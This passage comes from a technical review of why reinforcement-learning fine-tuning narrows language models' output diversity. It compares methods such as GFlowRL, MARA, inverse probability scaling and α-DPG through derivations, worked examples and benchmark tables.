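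Their method, GFlowRL, drops the network. When the policy matches the target, r/T + log(π0/π) equals log Z for every response, so GFlowRL estimates log Z by averaging this quantity over the responses it has already sampled for the prompt. When the policy doesn't match the target, the average is too low by KL(π‖p) in expectation, so it estimates the evidence lower bound instead. The average works well as a baseline because it centres the errors around zero, much as GRPO's group mean centres the rewards. GFlowRL also clips large errors, with a looser limit in one direction than in the other.

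| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks, average | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.5% | 32.8% | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 37.4% | 1,549 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2% | – | – |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0% | – | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 38.6% | 1,646 |

These are all models with 7 billion parameters. Clipping accounts for 3.9 of the 5.3 points that GFlowRL gained over FlowRL in mathematics, so the new estimate of log Z improved accuracy only a little. Its main benefit was stability. FlowRL failed to converge on two larger models that activate only part of their network for each token. GFlowRL raised the mathematics average from 74.5% to 78.3% on the 30-billion-parameter model and from 81.3% to 83.4% on the 235-billion-parameter model. GRPO reached 75.8% and 82.4% on the same two models.

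### What zero loss guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if training settles at a point with zero loss, the model there is the tilted distribution. The proof assumes that the model keeps giving every response a nonzero probability. They state that the result does not guarantee that training reaches this point.

The proof leaves out length normalisation, which both methods use. With it, a zero loss implies

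π(y) = π0(y) exp(|y| (r(y)/T − c)),

where |y| is the length of the response and the constant c makes the probabilities add to one. If all responses have 1,000 tokens, the effective inverse temperature is 1,000 times the nominal one. GFlowRL's setting of β = 8 becomes 8,000, and the target is practically the reference conditioned on a right answer.

Length normalisation also changes the target when responses differ in length. Suppose the reference gives a right answer 10% of the time, half of these with 1,000 tokens and half with 2,000. Both lengths earn the same reward, so the tilted distribution keeps them equally likely, but the length-normalised target produces the longer one 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues call the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group of responses. In this example, the distortion is larger on harder prompts. If the reference were right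 half the time, the longer answer's share would be 61%.

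## Why trained language models lose diversity

Language models often give a much narrower range of answers after reinforcement learning, even though the ideal solution of penalised training keeps every answer that the reference model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this property of the ideal solution that a penalised model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". But in experiments on formal theorem proving in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with GRPO answered one problem 16 times and wrote the same proof every time.

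That model was trained without a penalty, so the conclusion did not apply to it, but models trained with a penalty also lose diversity. Researchers call the concentration on a few outputs mode collapse. Entropy collapse is a fall in the average entropy of a model's next-token probabilities. The two usually occur together, but they are different. For example, a model that picks one of two memorised essays with its first token has almost no entropy per token, but it can still produce both essays. Entropy can also be high when a model makes only one argument, if it words that argument in a million ways.

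### Better on one attempt, worse on many

The loss of diversity is clearest when a model gets many attempts at each problem. Researchers measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

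Kruszewski and colleagues found this pattern with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. GRPO raised pass@1 on 200 unseen problems from 55.3% to 70.0% and lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%, a net loss of eleven problems. The original model overtook the trained one at about 16 attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls this mix of better single-attempt results and worse multi-attempt results a "central paradox" of training on checkable rewards.

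With a penalty and right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy is the tilted distribution. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/T) on every prompt, so pass@k cannot fall on any prompt. Without a penalty there are many optimal policies, but all of them answer every solvable problem correctly every time. If pass@k falls, then either training did not reach an optimum or what the model learned did not generalize to new problems. A model can also lose variety among its right answers while still solving the same problems, and the training target may cause that loss.

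### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often asks for a narrow distribution. Their argument compares two answers under the tilted distribution, where Z cancels:

log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) = log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/T.

If the reference gives both answers the same probability, their relative probability under the target depends only on the reward difference and T. At T = 0.001, a common setting, a difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely. The worse answer keeps a nonzero probability, as the corollary requires, but will practically never be sampled. This matters most with learned rewards, which almost never give two answers the same score. If two equally good stories get scores that differ by 0.01 through noise alone, the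 target at T = 0.001 still makes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as likely.

Two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so lowering T doesn't help a correct answer that started out rarer than another. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at one temperature, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. In one of the paper's small simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one had 1.0 and −5.95. The formula puts the crossover at T = 0.13, and the trained learner's more likely answer did change from the common one to the rare one between T = 0.15 and T = 0.10. This learner had a separate adjustable number for each of its 100 possible outputs, so it could represent any distribution over them. Its collapse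 at low temperatures is therefore good evidence that the target alone can reduce diversity.

Unequal rewards at a low T make the target narrower than the reference, whereas equal rewards only preserve an imbalance among right answers that the reference already had. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as mode collapse because they require a distribution with several modes to give every high-reward answer a high probability.

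### Changing the target with MARA

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the reward so that all good answers become equally likely. The designer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the good answer with the highest probability under the reference. Every good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + T log(π0(z)/π0(y)),

and the other answers keep their own rewards. Putting this into the tilted distribution cancels π0(y), so every good answer ends up with the weight π0(z) exp(r(z)/T).

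The adjustment can be tiny. If the reference model gives one good answer nine times the probability of another and T = 0.01, a reward bonus of 0.022 for the rarer answer changes the target from 90:10 to 50:50.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on chat prompts with a learned reward, then counted how many distinct answers it gave in ten tries at a creative request. The original model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96 and MARA 4.14, with standard errors of about 0.25. A version of MARA that penalises the forward divergence from the reference averaged 4.62. Both versions of MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a second reward model not used in training. But they showed no gain over GRPO on a measure based on similarity of meaning, and GRPO had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers. In drug design, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT,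 an established method, on each of two tasks. With a different reward weight, REINVENT found more on one of them.

MARA also gives up some of the protection that the reference provides. A checker that tests only the final result will accept a page of gibberish that ends in a right answer, and there are vastly more such responses than sensible ones. The exact MARA target gives all accepted responses the same probability, so almost all of its probability would fall on gibberish. This outcome is less likely in practice because the algorithm adjusts only answers that the model has just written. A learned reward adds another risk, because the bonus goes to high-scoring answers that are rare under the reference, and a reward model is most likely to overrate those.

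### When the model cannot represent the target

A broad target does not preserve diversity if the model cannot match it, and Dymetman argues that language models usually cannot. To give one right answer every time, a model only has to make each token of that answer nearly certain. To give all the right answers in the reference's proportions, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers branch. Since a low T favours whichever available policy is right most often, training pushes the model towards concentrated policies.

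Dymetman tested this on a problem small enough for exact calculation. The vocabulary has three tokens, which gives 27 sequences of length three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences are correct, and the reference model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model conditions its last token only on the middle one, so it cannot in general make the last token match the first. The ideal distribution is that of the reference model, conditioned on the sequence being correct.

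| Temperature T | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy fell from about 3.1 in the reference to 0.04 in the trained policy, while the ideal distribution has about 2.0. Dymetman also found that the trained policy was about 0.67 from the ideal in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A search over the same restricted family found a policy 0.37 from the ideal, so the restriction did not force the trained policy to be 0.67 away.

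The restriction does not fully explain the collapse either. At T = 0.2 the model mostly copied one token three times, which this family can do without error. A policy that writes only 000, 111 and 222, in the reference's proportions, is always right, as is one that always writes 000, but the first is closer to the reference and so scores higher on the penalised objective at every temperature. The ideal gives these three sequences about 51% of its probability, so this policy would be 0.49 from the ideal in total variation. The limits of the family can explain the loss of the other six right sequences, but the further fall from three sequences to one, which increased the distance to 0.67, was a failure of optimisation.

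Dymetman reports a second experiment that supports the same conclusion. The last token could depend on both earlier ones, so the model could represent the target exactly, but the policy still collapsed at low temperatures under exact gradient descent. The objective has only one minimum when the model can represent every distribution, so the policy cannot have settled in a worse one. It must have reached a nearly flat region, where progress towards the target is extremely slow. Starting from a solution found at a moderate temperature greatly reduced the collapse, as one would expect if the path of training caused it.

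### How training concentrates probability

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the path training takes matters for real language models too. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave either answer a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They repeated the training with several seeds and penalty coefficients from 0.001 upwards. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs ended with the model giving both numbers almost equally often.

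The model can represent a mixture, since the MARA runs learned one. Equal rewards preserve the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the target doesn't explain the collapse unless the original model almost never wrote one of the numbers. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred. Any run that settled on 2 ended on the answer that is less likely under the target. The paper uses the task to support its account of the target, but the result is better evidence for a problem with the training dynamics.

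Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism. Consider a learner that stores a logit for each outcome and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. For outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i(r_i − E[r]) − p_j(r_j − E[r]).

The gradient multiplies each outcome's advantage (its reward minus the average reward) by its current probability, as in the analysis by Mei and colleagues. So if two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one gains probability faster.

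Suppose there are two right answers and one wrong one, and the learner initially splits its right answers 60:40. Solving the equations shows that by the time its success rate has risen from 10% to 99%, the split is about 92:8. The split widens because the first answer receives larger updates throughout, even though the learner could reach 99% without dropping the second answer.

Maximising expected reward does not make this collapse inevitable, although Sinha and colleagues claim that it does, whatever the algorithm. With the natural policy gradient, the logits change in proportion to the advantage alone, so the right answers in this example stay at 60:40. A KL penalty also changes the objective so that its optimum restores the reference's ratio, although the pull towards that optimum is weak when T is small. The gap grows more and more slowly, because the advantages shrink as wrong answers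 disappear, whereas they say it widens exponentially.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's share of the current group of samples. A right answer that appears once in a group of 16 then earns eight times as much as one that appears eight times. In the idealised version, the logits change at the rate

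r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This is also the gradient of Σ r_i log p_i, so the method minimises the forward divergence from a reward-proportional target. It therefore changes both the target and the divergence, and its success cannot show which of the two was at fault.

The new target is much flatter than a Boltzmann distribution at low temperature. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.1, the best outcome gets only 1% of the probability. With right-or-wrong rewards, this problem disappears, and every right outcome gets an equal share of the probability.

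On HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, the researchers measured the share of all valid answers that a model's samples included.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the method reached 43.9% with 16 samples per group, 25.6% with 32 and the same limit on the scaling, and 17.6% with four. Small groups give only crude estimates of how common an outcome is. The method also requires someone to define when two answers count as the same outcome, which is easy for a graph but hard for an essay.

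The results in drug design are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues' method found 1,580 molecules above a reward threshold of 0.85, while their REINVENT baseline found 418. GX-Chen and colleagues found 1,614 with REINVENT, using a reward from the same source and the same budget of 10,000 evaluations. The implementations may differ, but the improvement could be largely due to a weak baseline.

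A grid experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of frequency better. Two goals have equal rewards, but 35 paths lead to one and seven to the other. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both goals early in training but ended up reaching the first almost every time. If the bonus counts the entropy of whole paths, the exact optimum uses all 42 paths equally and reaches the second goal 17% of the time, so the target accounts for some of the imbalance and training added the rest. With inverse probability scaling, the agent kept reaching both goals at similar rates, although it used only a few paths to each.

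### Entropy as something training spends

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied the fall in token entropy directly. They found that a model's performance during training followed its entropy S closely:

performance ≈ b − a·exp(S),

where a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, and the curve ends at b − a when no entropy is left. If the fit holds, developers can predict from early training how good a model will become unless they stop its entropy from running out.

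The fit does not show that lost entropy causes the gains. Both quantities change steadily during training, and a model that stops giving wrong answers will usually have less entropy for that reason alone. In Dymetman's small problem, even the ideal distribution has about 1.1 less entropy than the reference, so only the further fall from 2.0 to 0.04 was unnecessary.

A small change in the logits changes the entropy by minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its logit. Entropy therefore falls when likely actions also tend to have high advantages, as GX-Chen and colleagues summarise the result. This is common in pretrained models because their most likely tokens are often the right ones.

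Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2. If an update raises A's logit by 0.1, entropy falls by 0.022. If it raises B's logit instead, entropy rises by about as much. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, raising A's logit lowers entropy by only 0.005, and with an even split it has almost no effect. Most of the fall therefore comes from tokens where the model moderately favours one option and training increases that preference. Little comes from the many tokens that were already nearly certain.

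Cui and colleagues therefore restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Later in 2025, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues focused on a minority of high-entropy "forking" tokens, where a line of reasoning can branch. Training only on these tokens can improve reasoning, so the tokens that matter most for learning overlap with those where a model can lose the most diversity. Freezing them to preserve entropy would also prevent much of the learning.

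### Using a different divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that diversity disappears because a limited model approximates its target by minimizing the reverse divergence, not because of the target itself or the size of individual updates. Their target is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer. They replace the reverse divergence with a family of divergences indexed by α, which gives the forward divergence at α = 0 and approaches the reverse divergence as α approaches 1.

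In their algorithm, α-DPG, an answer y earns

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

where p is the target, π is the current model, and a cap of 10 keeps training stable. A wrong answer earns −1 because its target probability is zero. A right answer that already has its target probability earns 0. If the model gives a right answer only a tenth of its target probability, the answer earns 9 at α = 0 but just 0.002 at α = 0.999. A low α therefore rewards the model for recovering neglected answers, while an α near 1 rewards little besides being right.

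| Training on Lean proofs | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of proof commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| GRPO with T = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

The choice of α trades accuracy on a single attempt against the chance of success over many attempts. With α = 0.25, pass@1 is 8 percentage points lower than with GRPO without a penalty, and pass@256 is 7.5 points higher. Compared with the original model, α = 0.25 solves only four more of the 200 problems within 256 attempts.

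The third row weakens the case against the reverse divergence. GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 still uses that divergence, yet its results are close to those for α = 0. The GRPO run that lost the most diversity was not kept close to a reference model, so it differs from α-DPG in more than the choice of divergence.

That row also shows how far a trained model can be from its target. At T = 0.1, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a right proof by 22,000. A model that matched this distribution would almost always solve any problem that the original model solves once in 256 attempts, so its pass@1 would be near 86%. The trained model's is 60.7%. Some of this gap is a failure to generalise, because the test problems were new to the model, but the model is so far from its target that the target's exact shape can hardly explain its behaviour.

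*The Choice of Divergence* also argues for replacing the reverse divergence. Dymetman reports that the paper's forward and Jensen–Shannon versions (the latter compares both distributions with their average) improved pass@1 as well as pass@k, so diversity does not always reduce accuracy.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DMPO, a method that also aims for the advantages of the forward divergence but works within each group of sampled answers. DMPO calculates a Boltzmann distribution over the group from the rewards and a second distribution from the model's average log-probability per token, then adds the squared difference between the two to GRPO's loss. The researchers chose squared error because the gradient of the forward divergence can explode when the model gives an answer very little probability.

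They tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are good. They scored solutions relative to those of a strong conventional solver, counting invalid ones as zero. The average score rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. On the text problems, DMPO found valid solutions 85.3% of the time, less often than the method of Cui and colleagues (87.2%) or another method, GPG (88.6%), although GPG's solutions were much worse.

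These results show better answers, but they are not direct evidence of more varied ones because the scores do not count different solutions. DMPO's token entropy was lower than GRPO's. This may be because DMPO uses per-token averages, which multiply the effective inverse temperature by the length of the answer, as length normalisation does in FlowRL and GFlowRL. Therefore, only equally rewarded answers of similar length are meant to remain about equally likely.

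### Telling the causes apart

The small experiments separate the three causes better than the large ones do. GX-Chen and colleagues' 100-output learner had no limits on what it could represent, and its output distribution narrowed as its target did. Dymetman's unrestricted model collapsed even though its target was broad, so of the three causes, only the training dynamics can explain the collapse. No experiment on a large language model isolates the effect of a limit on representation, because researchers cannot search all settings of the model's weights for a better policy.

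Researchers can check whether a model has reached its target by measuring how much training changed the log of the ratio of two answers' probabilities. If the change equals the reward difference divided by T for many pairs, the model has matched the target, and a broader distribution requires a different reward, temperature or reference. If training changed the ratio for equally rewarded answers, the target did not cause that change.

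Researchers can distinguish the other two causes, training dynamics and the limits of what the model can represent, by changing the path training takes while keeping the same final objective. Dymetman's test starts from a moderate temperature. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually, but they have not run this test. If the final model is more diverse than one trained at the high α throughout, the training dynamics matter. If both models are equally narrow, the best policy the model can represent is probably narrow too.

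### When narrowing is harmless

Training reduces diversity in part by removing mistakes. If a question has one right answer and the wording does not matter, an ideal assistant gives that answer every time. Losing paraphrases of a proof is also harmless, as long as the model can still find a proof for every problem it could solve before.

Which model is better also depends on how many answers people will use. In the Lean experiments, the GRPO model was better for anyone who could check fewer than about 16 proofs per problem, but the original model was better for someone who could check 256, because a proof checker discards failures automatically and a single success is enough.

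Losing diversity during training can do harm even if users will only ever see one answer, because GRPO provides no learning signal on a prompt when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. With open-ended requests, individual users may not notice the harm, since someone who asks once for a story idea cannot tell that everyone else who asks gets the same one.
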